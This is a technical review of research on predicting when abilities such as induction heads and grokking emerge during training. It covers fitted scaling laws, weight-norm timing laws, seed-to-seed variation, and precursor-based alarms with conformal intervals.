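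dw/dt = λeᵃ

da/dt = λweᵃ

Dividing the second equation by the first gives da/dw = w, so a = w²/2. The time until w and a shoot upwards is then

t = (1/λ) ∫₀^∞ e^(−w²/2) dw ≈ 1.25 C√d

For the same example, this expression gives about 2,570, within 10% of the fitted law. The expression also has no logarithm, which explains why a simple power law fits the simulations so well.

Repetition shortens the plateau, both within a sequence and across sequences. If the relevant vector appears r times in the sequence, it gets r times as much attention at the start, and the plateau is r times shorter. If one particular vector fills the relevant position in a share p of all sequences, the model learns to handle that vector early, which increases attention to the right position and speeds up learning for all the others. According to the theory, this shortens the plateau by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²),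 which is about 4 for p = 0.5 and d = 64.

### From the toy model to transformers

Zucchet and colleagues then trained transformers on versions of the same task. The table gives the exponents of the fitted power laws.

| Model | Dimension d | Context C | Repeats r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gradient descent | 0.49 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 | not varied |
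| One-layer transformer, SGD | 1.44 | 1.07 | not varied |

The exponents for C and r are equal and opposite because the researchers assumed that only the ratio C/r matters. The fits were still very close, so the assumption seems reasonable for this task.

Replacing Adam with SGD made the plateau almost a hundred times longer on the hardest versions of the task. Doubling the context multiplied the plateau's length by 2.1 under SGD and by 1.5 under Adam, so a data correction measured with one optimizer may be wrong for another.

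The exponents also depend on details of the task. In most transformer runs, the relevant vector appeared at a random position with a marker attached. When its position stayed the same throughout training, the context exponent under Adam fell to about 0.3. The theory predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

In a second task, which is closer to induction, the model sees a list of paired tokens followed by one token from the list, and has to output that token's partner. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the 2.25 power of the number of pairs, so doubling the number of pairs multiplied the time by nearly five. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is high because two attention layers have to learn together.

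*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a simplified two-layer transformer, in which the time for an induction head to emerge grows as the square of the number of pairs. The model first learns to output an average of everything in the context, which contains only a weak signal of the right answer. The second layer then learns to attend to the matching item, but it relies on a first layer whose attention is still spread over the whole list. Each layer weakens the signal in proportion to the length of the list. Once the second layer works, the first quickly learns to attend to the preceding token.

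In the paired-token task, repeating the relevant pair within the context made the ability appear up to four times sooner. Batch size had about as large an effect in the CC-100 runs, where going from 16 to 512 sequences cut the number of steps to a quarter. Data can therefore matter as much as an optimizer setting, although the evidence for a data effect this large comes from artificial tasks. With too much repetition, the model could do well in training by choosing the most frequent partner token, a shortcut that failed on test lists without repetition.

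### Does a longer context bring induction forward or delay it?

Under the law fitted to the CC-100 runs, doubling the context makes induction heads form in about 35% fewer steps. In the paired-token task, a longer context severely delayed them. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to the trade-off described earlier, in which a longer context provides more tokens per step and more repetition but makes the search harder.

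The two benefits are largely missing from the artificial tasks. A language model learns from its prediction at every position, so a sequence twice as long gives it twice as many predictions. In the paired-token task, the model gives one answer per sequence, so a longer list adds wrong candidates but no extra answers. Repetition doesn't increase either, unless the researchers add it. In CC-100, by contrast, going from 64 to 1,024 tokens raises the frequency from 0.17 to 0.46 and the reliability from 0.07 to 0.14.

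Baherwani and colleagues isolated the difficulty of learning where to attend in two synthetic tasks. In the first, the model is given a row of random bits and has to produce a second row. Each new bit depends on whether a fixed subset of the old bits contains an odd or even number of ones, so the model has to learn which old bits to attend to. With 8 bits, it learned subsets of any size. With 16, subsets of about half the bits were the hardest. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each new bit depended on a single old bit or on all of them. A short context therefore doesn't guarantee early learning, because the attention pattern can be hard to learn.

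The second task used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model had to work out which of 256 rules applied and predict the following rows. Baherwani and colleagues lengthened the rows and put fewer sequences in each batch to keep the number of tokens per step the same. The plateau grew longer, and with 512 cells per row the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased the model's attention towards the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length. This is strong evidence that the delay came from learning which cells to attend to.

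They also varied the number of rows while keeping the row length fixed. Adding rows at first shortened the plateau, because a very short sequence contains too little information to identify the rule, but adding more eventually lengthened it. Aoyama and colleagues suspect a similar reversal in language at very long contexts. The turning point could be very different, though, because an induction head has to find its target by content, whereas cells in the automata always attend to the same relative positions.

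When the number of tokens per step is fixed, the published law predicts that a capability will appear in slightly fewer steps with a longer context. Doubling the context and halving the batch multiplies the predicted number of steps by 2^(0.37 − 0.62), or about 0.84, although the two exponents are weak evidence for this comparison. A direct test would compare a batch of 32 at a context of 1,024 with a batch of 16 at a context of 2,048, since both process 32,768 tokens per step.

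### Using the law on another corpus

Frequency and reliability are easy to measure before training because measuring them requires only a sample of tokenized text. Aoyama and colleagues measured them for four corpora. The table gives averages for sequences of 1,024 tokens with both the GPT-2 tokenizer from the original runs and the newer Llama 3 tokenizer.

| Corpus | Frequency (GPT-2) | Reliability (GPT-2) | Reliability (Llama 3) |
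|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| FineWeb | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Dolma | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| The Pile | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Repeated tokens are almost four times as reliable in the Pile as in CC-100. The six Pythia models used to fit the law were trained on the Pile, so they differed from the small models in corpus as well as in batch size and context length. Some of the fitted effect of the optimizer settings may therefore be due to repetition. The size of this bias is unknown because nobody has trained otherwise identical models on the two corpora and compared when the capability appears.

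The tokenizer has to stay fixed along with the corpus. A tokenizer with a smaller vocabulary splits more words into pieces, and those pieces recur together. On CC-100, switching from Llama 3's tokenizer to T5's, which has a quarter of the vocabulary, raises the reliability from 0.12 to 0.17. If the mixture of text changes during the run, the relevant sample is the text the model will see before the capability is expected to appear, rather than the whole corpus.

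The starting weights also affect when a capability appears. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models with Pythia's settings on a different web corpus, C4. Across four seeds, models first trained on synthetic sequences tended to learn to complete a repeated word earlier than models that started from random weights. None of the models could copy a longer string after 5,000 steps. The researchers suspect that the change of corpus caused this failure, but they had no matching run on the original data.

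If the corpus or tokenizer differs from the one used to fit the law, the simplest way to correct the forecast is to do a short pilot run on the new text, with the same architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule as the original runs. For example, the law might predict that induction heads will form at step 2,900 for a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, but in the pilot they form at step 2,000. Multiplying the other forecasts by 2,000/2,900, or 0.69, would then move the prediction for a batch of 128 from step 1,350 to about step 930.

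This correction assumes that the new text changes every date by the same factor. This assumption is more plausible across batch sizes than across context lengths, because repetition grows with context at different rates in different corpora. As the context grows from 64 to 1,024 tokens, reliability doubles in CC-100 but rises by 50% in the Pile. A team that also plans to change the context length needs pilot runs at two or more lengths to estimate a new context exponent.

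## Forecasting delayed generalization from learning rate and weight decay

The law for induction heads has no term for learning rate or weight decay. In grokking, a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training examples, and researchers have derived a formula for this delay that depends mainly on those two settings. It is the most explicit timing law for any abrupt change in training, although experimental results conflict on how well it holds.

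### Weight decay as a clock

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, start their derivation at memorization, the first step at which training accuracy reaches 99%. The delay runs from there to the first step with 99% accuracy on held-out equations. Let V be the squared weight norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the weights. Gradients are small once the network has memorized its examples, so suppose at first that they are zero. Each AdamW step then only multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight-decay coefficient. The squared norm becomes

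V_next = (1 − ηλ)² V

When ηλ is small, the squared norm V falls exponentially at a rate of about 2ηλ per step. If the network generalizes when V reaches a threshold V*, the delay after memorization is log(V_mem/V*)/(2ηλ) steps, where V_mem is the value of V at memorization.

In practice the gradients aren't zero, and Adam's rescaling lets even tiny ones move the weights noticeably. This slows the shrinkage. Truong and colleagues measured the actual rate and wrote it as a fraction κ of 2ηλ, which gives the first-passage law:

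delay ≈ log(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ)

For a one-layer transformer, κ was about 0.24. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, 2κηλ is 0.00048, so V shrinks by a factor of e about every 2,080 steps. The predicted delay is 2,080 steps multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of V_mem to the threshold. For a given ratio, halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the delay. In experiments at these settings, V_mem was about 11,800 and the threshold about 2,500. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.55, which gives a predicted delay of about 3,200 steps. The actual delay was roughly 2,800 steps.

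The same reasoning suggests how to handle a learning rate that changes during training, though the experiments don't test this. Each step lowers log V by 2κλ times the current learning rate, so the forecaster can add up the learning rates until the sum reaches the required total, which is about 3.2 in the example. In a 6,000-step run whose learning rate falls from 0.001 to zero along a cosine curve, the sum reaches only 3.0, so the run would end before the network generalized.

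### How well the law predicts new runs

Truong and colleagues estimated κ (0.252) and V* (2,501) from ten runs that all used a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and arithmetic modulo 97. They used these estimates to predict the delay in 26 runs of a one-layer transformer with other learning rates and weight decays. The mean error was 17.7% for delays that ranged over a factor of 41. Repeated runs at the original setting varied by about 20%, so the law was about as accurate as random variation allows.

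Each of these predictions used the run's own V_mem as well as its settings, and V_mem is unknown until the network has memorized its training set. At the main setting, the network memorizes the set at about step 200 and generalizes at about step 3,000. An evaluator could therefore schedule most of the later checkpoints after memorization, but not before the run starts.

A simpler forecast needs only the settings and one pilot run. The pilot took about 3,000 steps to generalize when ηλ was 0.001, so the forecast for any other setting is 3/(ηλ) steps. The table compares these forecasts, which are calculated here and are not from the paper, with the median number of steps the networks took to generalize.

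| Learning rate | Weight decay | Observed steps | 3/(ηλ) | Mean error of the first-passage law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 35,600 | 30,000 | 10% |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 15% |
| 0.002 | 1 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 14% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 7,700 | 6,000 | 31% |
| 0.001 | 0.387 | 10,500 | 7,800 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 16,300 | 10,000 | 23% |
| 0.001 | 0.194 | 23,900 | 15,500 | 17% |
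| 0.001 | 0.097 | 45,550 | 31,000 | 18% |

The simple rule's forecasts differ from these medians by 23% on average. The rule works well when only the learning rate changes, but its forecasts are up to 39% too early when weight decay is weak. It works as well as it does because the threshold tends to be a similar fraction of V_mem in every run, so the logarithm in the law hardly changes. Across 15 settings of the one-layer transformer, that fraction averaged 0.195 and stayed between 0.155 and 0.245.

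Changing the task increased the forecast error more. When Truong and colleagues added runs with other moduli, the mean error over 46 runs rose to 23.3%, and for arithmetic modulo 53 it was about 70%. They attribute the larger errors to the threshold, which was 1,203 for modulus 53 instead of 2,501. But using the correct threshold only raises the forecast from about 2,100 steps to 3,600, while the networks took about 8,100. Part of the remaining gap may arise because they measured the threshold at 50% validation accuracy and the end of the delay at 99%.

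The constant κ has to come from a pilot with the same architecture. It was 0.21 for a network without attention, 0.37 for a two-layer transformer without layer normalization (which rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size), and 0.175 for a two-layer transformer with it. For the same ratio of norms, the transformer with layer normalization would take twice as long to generalize as the one without. The paper reports a mean error of 18.0% after adding eight runs of the attention-free network, but this is weak evidence that the constants transfer, because four of the ten calibration runs also used that architecture.

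Part of the difference in κ comes from how the researchers fitted it. Under AdamW, the norm falls towards a floor where weight decay balances the gradient steps, and a straight line fitted to log V underestimates the rate near that floor. When they fitted a curve with a floor instead, the estimated rate for the first two-layer transformer rose from 0.37 to 0.67 times 2ηλ.

### Whether the shrinking norm causes generalization

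Truong and colleagues tested the mechanism by intervening at the moment of memorization, with three runs for each intervention. All three networks without an intervention generalized. No network generalized within 30,000 steps when the researchers either rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm constant or turned off weight decay.

A third intervention is harder to reconcile with the law. Multiplying all the weights by 0.9 once, at memorization, cuts V by 19%, which should bring generalization forward by about 440 steps. The median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 later. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the size of the weights isn't enough by itself to predict when generalization occurs.

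The researchers' explanation is that the weights must also change direction. Shrinking every weight by the same proportion doesn't change their direction, so most predictions stay the same. In the networks that generalized, the weights had turned about 47 degrees from their direction at memorization by the time validation accuracy passed 50%. In the frozen networks, they turned only 10 to 13 degrees.

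Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, published in June by an overlapping team, held the norm at a chosen level throughout training. They first found the critical norm, at which an untouched network generalizes, and then trained networks with the norm fixed at ρ times that value. The networks generalized at every norm tested, so the critical norm isn't a requirement. But the time they took grew exponentially:

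steps to generalize ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

Holding the norm 10% higher therefore doubled the time. In a second architecture, with attention but no layer normalization, the exponent was about 15, so the same 10% increase multiplied the time by 4.5. Above about 1.25 times the critical norm, the time grew more slowly than exponentially.

The May and June laws describe different kinds of training. May's law, in which the delay is logarithmic in a ratio of norms, describes training in which the norm was free to fall, as it was in the main runs. The June experiments prevented the norm from falling, and their law makes the delay exponential in the norm. Both laws could hold if the network makes progress towards the general solution at every norm, but much faster at low ones. By the June formula, progress at the critical norm is 6.5 times as fast as at a norm 25% higher. Most of the progress in an ordinary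 run would then come near the end of the norm's decline, which would look like crossing a threshold.

The 30,000 steps in the freezing experiment may have been too few for generalization to appear. The frozen norm was about 2.3 times the norm at which untouched networks generalized, and the June results suggest a very long delay at that level. An evaluator who sees no generalization by the end of a run can't conclude that more training would never produce it.

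### When halving the learning rate more than doubles the time

The first-passage law implies that halving the learning rate doubles the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, March 2026), published by the same group two months earlier, reports results that don't fit this rule. Both papers trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1. The table gives the typical number of steps to generalize in each paper.

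| Learning rate | March runs | May runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | about 3,000 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 7,000 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | not tested |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 35,600 |

In the May runs, a 20-fold cut in the learning rate multiplied the time to generalize by 21, close to the 20 that the law predicts, but in the March runs the same cut multiplied it by 119. The four successive cuts in March multiplied it by 2.10, 3.00, 6.76 and 2.81, whereas the law predicts 2, 2, 2.5 and 2. The paper describes all four cuts as halvings, but the third is 2.5-fold. The true increase in March may be even larger, because one of the five networks at the lowest learning rate had not generalized by the end of its run.

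Truong and colleagues reported that a straight line in 1/η, where η is the learning rate, fits the March data with an R² of 0.92. But that line predicts about −70 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and −5,400 at 0.002. The R² is high mostly because of the very slow runs at the lowest learning rates.

Their explanation is that gradient noise keeps the norm from falling below a floor of ησ²/λ, where σ² is the size of the noise. But a lower learning rate also lowers this floor, which should make the threshold easier to reach. So the number of steps times the learning rate should fall slightly, but it rose from 1.7 to 10. They also suggest that the norm at memorization depends on the learning rate. For this to explain the whole rise, the ratio of norms would have to grow from about 13 to more than a million.

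Two design differences are better candidates. The March networks trained on 50% of the possible equations in batches of 512, and the May networks on 40% with the whole training set in every batch. The share of equations could explain why the March runs were faster at the main setting, since networks generalize sooner with more training data. It's less clear why that share would change the effect of the learning rate. Gradient noise might, because its influence on the weights depends on the learning rate, and full batches have no sampling noise. This is a conjecture, since the two papers differ in both respects.

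The two sets of runs also differ under strong weight decay. At a weight decay of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, all three of the May transformers generalized, typically after about 1,400 steps. Only three of the ten March networks did, after more than 40,000 steps on average. In the March runs, weight decay had already shrunk the norm so much by the time of memorization that the norm no longer separated the two solutions. A forecast based on 3/(ηλ) would have been wrong by a factor of almost 30 for the networks that generalized, and would not have predicted that the other seven would fail to generalize.

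### A regression with weaker effects

In September, Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, took a more empirical approach, with 384 combinations of settings for networks without attention. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps. Kataria fitted their times with a power law:

steps to generalize ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64)

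H is the width of the network and D is the share of possible equations in the training set. In the regression, doubling the learning rate cuts the time to generalization by 29% and doubling the weight decay cuts it by 36%, whereas the first-passage law predicts 50% for each. The gap grows quickly for larger changes. If both settings are reduced tenfold, the regression predicts that generalization will take 14 times as long, and the first-passage law predicts 100 times as long.

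The laws disagree partly because they predict different quantities. Kataria's regression predicts the total number of steps, including those before memorization, while the first-passage law predicts only the delay after it. In the March data, cutting weight decay from 1 to 0.1 multiplied the total time by 6 but the delay by 12, from about 990 to 12,100 steps (calculated here from the paper's norm-adjusted figures). Memorization took up half of the total at the stronger decay and very little at the weaker one. A regression on total time will therefore give a smaller exponent for weight decay even if the delay follows the 1/λ rule.

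The range of settings probably matters too. Kataria used learning rates from 0.001 to 0.03, almost entirely above the range in the May paper. With a learning rate of 0.03 and a weight decay of 3, the rule 3/(ηλ) gives 33 steps, and a network may need longer than that just to fit its training examples. Such runs pull the fitted exponents toward zero. Leaving out the 59 runs that never generalized has the same effect, because fewer than 60% of networks generalized at the weakest decay, so the missing times are mostly long.

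The regression explained 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time. Adding an indicator for the task and terms that let the settings interact raised this to 82%. The interactions were substantial. For example, weight decay mattered less when the training set was larger, so no single exponent for weight decay can be right for every amount of data. Each combination of settings was run with only one random seed, but reruns of ten combinations typically varied by 8%, too little to explain most of the remaining error.

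One of Kataria's measurements supports a norm clock. In 14 runs with a clear delay, the norm at generalization was typically 0.42 times the norm at memorization. Squaring this gives 0.18, close to the 0.195 that Truong and colleagues found for the one-layer transformer. The speed at which the norm fell after memorization predicted when a network would generalize, but the norm at memorization did not. This is expected if the threshold is a fixed fraction of V_mem rather than a fixed number.

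Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) found stronger support for the inverse rule in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, an independent study also from September. They trained networks across an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, and a transformer across a 42 by 45 grid. In both, the time to generalize scaled as 1/(ηλ).

Their explanation doesn't use a norm threshold. Weight decay prevents the network from fitting its targets exactly, and the small remaining error keeps changing what the network has learned. Let Λ be the strength with which the network can adjust its output along one useful pattern. Once the initial fit is over, their simplified equation for Λ is

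dΛ/dτ = 2[ay/(Λ + 2λ′) − Λ], where τ = ηλ × steps

Here y is the size of the pattern in the correct answers, a measures how strongly the remaining error increases Λ, and λ′ is the weight decay adjusted for the scale of the loss. When weight decay is weak, λ′ inside the brackets has little effect, and the learning rate and weight decay enter only through τ. The network then generalizes at a fixed value of τ, so the number of steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ). With stronger decay, Λ approaches the required level more slowly, and if the decay exceeds a critical value, Λ never reaches that level. This is another reason to distrust a single exponent fitted across both weak and strong decay.

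These grids used squared error as the loss and included weight decay in the gradient, whereas AdamW applies it separately, so they confirm the form of the rule but not the value of κ. Pracher and colleagues also point out that simple linear models, whose features never change, can show the same 1/(ηλ) timing, so a forecast can succeed even if the proposed mechanism is wrong.

### Batch size, steps and epochs

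The first-passage law has no term for batch size, because AdamW applies weight decay once per step however many examples the batch contains. If the learning rate stays the same, quadrupling the batch size should leave the delay unchanged in steps and quadruple it in examples. If the team also doubles the learning rate, following the square-root rule, the delay should halve in steps and double in examples. These predictions assume that batch size doesn't affect κ or the ratio of norms, but the differences between the March and May results make that doubtful.

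Comparisons are difficult because some studies count epochs, or passes through the training set. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured two times in this unit for small transformers of different sizes. The generalization time is the number of epochs a model needs to reach 99% accuracy on held-out division problems. The memorization time comes from separate runs in which the answers are random, so that the model can only memorize them. It followed the formula

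memorization time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f) epochs

where f is the information in the training answers divided by the model's storage capacity, which Song and Ye estimated at 0.785 bits per weight. Half the division table modulo 113 contains about 43,300 bits. A model with 150,000 weights would need about 720 epochs to memorize random answers of that size, and one with 500,000 weights about 41. Larger models memorize sooner, and a consistent delay begins at roughly the size where memorization becomes faster than generalization. Smaller models can generalize without any delay, in which case a law for the delay has nothing to predict.

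The March runs used batches of 512 from about 4,700 examples, so an epoch took about nine steps. At the main setting, those networks generalized after 1,760 steps, or about 190 epochs. The May networks used the whole training set as one batch, so each epoch was a single step, and they generalized after about 3,000 steps. The March networks were therefore 1.7 times as fast in steps and 16 times as fast in epochs. By Kataria's exponent for data, their larger training set alone would make them 1.6 times as fast. That would explain nearly all of the difference in steps, although the exponent comes from a different architecture. The larger difference in epochs mostly reflects the number of weight updates per epoch, so it isn't evidence that small batches make each update more effective.

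### Why language-model pretraining may not follow these laws

The grokking delay starts when the model memorizes its training data. Pretraining has no equivalent starting point if the model sees most of its text only once, because the loss on each new batch already measures performance on unseen text. Training performance therefore doesn't stay perfect for a long period while held-out performance is poor.

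The derivation also holds only if the gradients become small enough for weight decay to control the weight norm. A language model never predicts its training text perfectly, so its gradients keep pushing on the weights throughout the run. Truong and colleagues give this as a reason why their law might not extend to natural language, which they did not test. Layer normalization, common in language models, is a further complication because it weakened the connection between the size of the weights and the network's output in the June experiments.

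The small language model described at the start had a peak learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1, so 3/(ηλ) is 60,000 steps, almost the length of the whole run. Accounting for the decay of the learning rate would move the predicted step past the end of the run. The model's induction heads formed at about step 3,000, so the slow shrinkage of the weights that determines when grokking happens doesn't determine when induction heads form.

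The laws are more likely to be useful when a team trains a model for many epochs on a small, fixed dataset, as sometimes happens in fine-tuning. The team would still need a pilot run to check that held-out performance lags behind training performance and to measure the constant that replaces 3 in the rule.

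## Allowing for random seeds and updating the forecast during the run

The laws for induction heads and grokking predict the same date for every run with the same settings. The actual dates vary because each run starts from different random weights and usually gets its training data in a different order. A number called the random seed fixes both, but nobody can tell from the seed whether a run will be early or late. A forecaster can estimate the spread from repeated runs, then narrow the forecast once the run being forecast shows early signs of the change.

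In the small language models that Aoyama and colleagues trained, the step at which a capability appeared varied between seeds at the same setting, with standard deviations of 2 to 16%. Grokking can vary far more. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with 30 different seeds. Every network fitted its training examples within 250 steps, but 29 of them took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on held-out equations, and the other hadn't reached it when training stopped at step 25,000. The rule 3/(ηλ) predicts step 3,000 for all 30. They were probably all late because they trained on only 30% of the equations, a smaller share than the networks on which the rule is based, but that doesn't explain why some took three times as long as others.

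### Ten seeds of Pythia

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more versions of each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million weights, and changed only the seeds. With the originals, this gives ten runs at each size. The seeds changed the starting weights and the make-up of the batches together, so the runs can't show which of the two matters more.

Baherwani and colleagues used these 50 runs to find when four abilities appeared, testing each with one prompt. In the copying task, the prompt counts from 1 to 9, starts again at 1 and stops at 8, and the model should continue with 9. The step at which this ability appeared varied widely. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million acquired it, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also acquired it earlier on average. Another ability, finishing a word that had appeared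 before in the text, came early even in small models. But models trained from most seeds often could not work out that John gives something to Mary and not to himself, even at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million weights).

The researchers suggest that larger models develop the capability earlier because they have more attention heads, and each head has a separate chance of finding the right attention pattern. In their synthetic tasks, adding heads consistently lowered the final loss. This is only indirect evidence about Pythia, whose larger models also differ in depth and learning rate.

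Broad measures of performance vary much less between seeds. Van der Wal's team found similar benchmark scores across the ten runs at each size, apart from two runs of the 410-million-weight model whose loss suddenly spiked. But runs with similar scores often gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between pairs of runs settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An average over many questions can therefore look predictable even when the timing of any single ability is unpredictable.

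van der Wal and colleagues also sorted each run's checkpoints into five stages, using statistics of the weights such as their size and variance. Every run of the 160-million-weight model left the first stage at step 2,000. In the 410-million-weight model, the average was step 18,000 with a standard deviation of 22,600, even without the two unstable runs. These stages don't correspond to particular abilities, but the contrast is a warning against assuming that a larger model will vary as little as a small pilot did.

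### Why model size matters for some dates and not others

The Pythia results seem to conflict with the finding by Aoyama's team that model size has no significant effect on when induction heads form, possibly because the two teams dated different events. For the induction law, Aoyama's team dated the start of the rise in a head's attention score, whereas Baherwani and colleagues dated the first correct answer to a written prompt.

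A model can reach the first of these long before the second. The head may still be weak, or other parts of the model may push the output towards a different token. The model may also have the mechanism but not yet use it on that kind of prompt. Baherwani's team suspect that separate mechanisms control when to copy and how to copy, and that a model may learn them at different rates.

The model sizes also differ, since the law covers models from 50 million to 6.9 billion weights and the ten-seed runs start at 14 million. Among the Pythia models that Chen and colleagues retrained, the smallest had the biggest delays. On the prompt closest to plain induction, finishing a repeated word, even small models succeeded early. It is therefore reasonable to use the law without a size correction to forecast when the attention score starts to rise in models of more than about 50 million weights. For a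 test with written prompts, an evaluator should expect smaller models to succeed later and less consistently.

### When some runs never succeed

The seed can also determine whether an ability appears at all. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly failed. As the models became wider or deeper, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. An evaluator who trained only one model of each size would therefore probably see a sudden threshold.

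They found a similar split in grammar. Six-layer models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. Of 80 runs, most applied the correct rule to almost every new sentence, while some applied it to none. The mix of training data also affected how many runs failed. In the earlier experiment, runs split when exam questions made up 10% of the training data. At 5% most runs failed, and above 20% all 80 scored around or above chance. The split was not visible in the overall training loss, which formed a single smooth cluster across seeds.

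These experiments compared finished models, so they don't show when abilities appeared during training. They do imply that a forecast needs both the probability that the ability appears before the run ends and the likely timing if it does. Suppose eight of ten pilot runs acquire an ability, and the median time among those eight is step 40,000. By that step, only four of the ten have it. A new run that still lacks the ability then resembles the other six pilots, four of which acquired it later, so its probability of acquiring it by the end of the run has fallen from 80% to 67%.

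### The previous-token head as a warning

A measurement taken during the run can narrow the forecast further. Howe ran the most complete test of this idea, training 30 two-layer models on synthetic languages with identical settings and different seeds. Some stretches of the training text repeated at varying distances, so induction heads would help the models predict the repeats. The models formed these heads between steps 5,650 and 7,400, by the copy-advantage criterion described earlier.

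An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the previous-token head should appear first. An internal change that comes before a capability and can be used to predict when it will appear is called a precursor. Howe measured how strongly each first-layer head attended to the preceding token and set an alarm for when the highest score reached 0.10. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before induction, with a median of 975. The runs reached induction in almost the same order as their alarms, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

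Training loss ranked the runs equally well, also with a rank correlation of 0.977, when Howe chose the best loss threshold in hindsight. But the loss crossed that threshold a median of only 50 steps before the event, and in at least one run it crossed afterward. The transition was already under way by the time of the crossing, so the threshold detected it but gave no useful warning. Early improvements in copying, before the main jump, were almost uncorrelated with the event's timing (−0.03).

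Howe used split conformal prediction to turn the alarm into a forecast with an interval. For each of the first 15 runs, the forecast was the alarm step plus 975, and the error was its distance from the actual event. The method uses these errors to make the interval wide enough that it should contain the event in a chosen share of new runs, here 90%. With only 15 errors, the standard version has to use the largest one. The intervals had a median width of 300 steps and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs.

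Without the alarm, a forecaster who knew the results of all 30 runs could have said only that the next result would probably fall within a range of about 1,750 steps. The alarm narrowed that range to 300 steps, but gave only about 975 steps' notice. Fifteen successes out of 15 are compatible with true coverage as low as 82%, and this first test wasn't blind.

Howe then kept the rule unchanged and applied it to new runs. All ten events fell inside the interval for ten wider models trained on text with less repetition, as did nine of ten for models trained on a newly generated language. The method's guarantee doesn't cover such changes, because it assumes that new runs differ from the calibration runs only by chance. These results are therefore better evidence for the rule than the first test.

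### Counting false alarms

Howe also needed runs in which induction could not form, because an alarm that went off in every run would never miss an event. Ten of these blocked runs used the same language without any repetition, which removed the reason to learn induction. The other five used one-layer models, which can't form induction heads. The alarm didn't go off in any of the 15 runs. In the runs without repetition, the previous-token score never rose above 0.061.

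This result surprised Howe, who had expected previous-token heads to form anyway. The likely reason is that the next token in this language depended only on the current one, so a head attending one token further back helped only when text repeated. In real text, the preceding token is often informative even without repetition.

Howe therefore built a second language in which the next token depended on the previous token as well as the current one, so that previous-token heads helped with ordinary prediction. The simple alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, although induction never followed. It had correctly detected a previous-token head, but the model was using that head for ordinary prediction.

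The fix was to require both a previous-token head and some early improvement in copying at the same evaluation. Neither sign was reliable alone, since the copying signal also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs. Together they gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs, and they ranked ten successful runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all of Howe's experiments, the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. If those runs were a random sample, this would rule out a false-alarm rate above about 9%. But they came from a few deliberately simple designs, and the combined rule could still give false alarms in another language.

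### How optimizer settings change the warning time

The rule of adding 975 steps to the alarm step failed once the optimizer settings changed. Halving the learning rate multiplied the gap between alarm and event by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. A gap of 975 steps would become about 2,200 or 2,300, so an interval of 150 steps either side of the old forecast would end more than 1,000 steps before the event.

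The ratio of the two dates was much more stable. Across 80 runs with different learning rates, batch sizes, model widths and languages, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, and half of the runs were between 82.5% and 86.5%. This gives a proportional rule:

event step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

Howe found this pattern after looking at the data, then set an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it on five new runs at an untried learning rate. All five events fell inside the interval, but five successes out of five are compatible with a true coverage as low as 55%. The stronger evidence is that the events came at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm step, all within about 3% of the predicted 1.19. No blind test changed the batch size, so the evidence on batch size comes only from the runs Howe used to find the rule.

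The table compares the two rules for an alarm at step 5,500.

| Rule | Forecast | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm plus 975 steps | 6,475 | 6,325 to 6,625 | 300 steps |
| 1.19 times the alarm step | 6,545 | 6,105 to 7,480 | 1,375 steps |

The proportional rule is safer under new settings, but its interval is more than four times as wide and hardly narrower than the 1,750-step spread of the original 30 runs. A team that has already trained several seeds at the planned settings would do better with a fixed offset from those runs.

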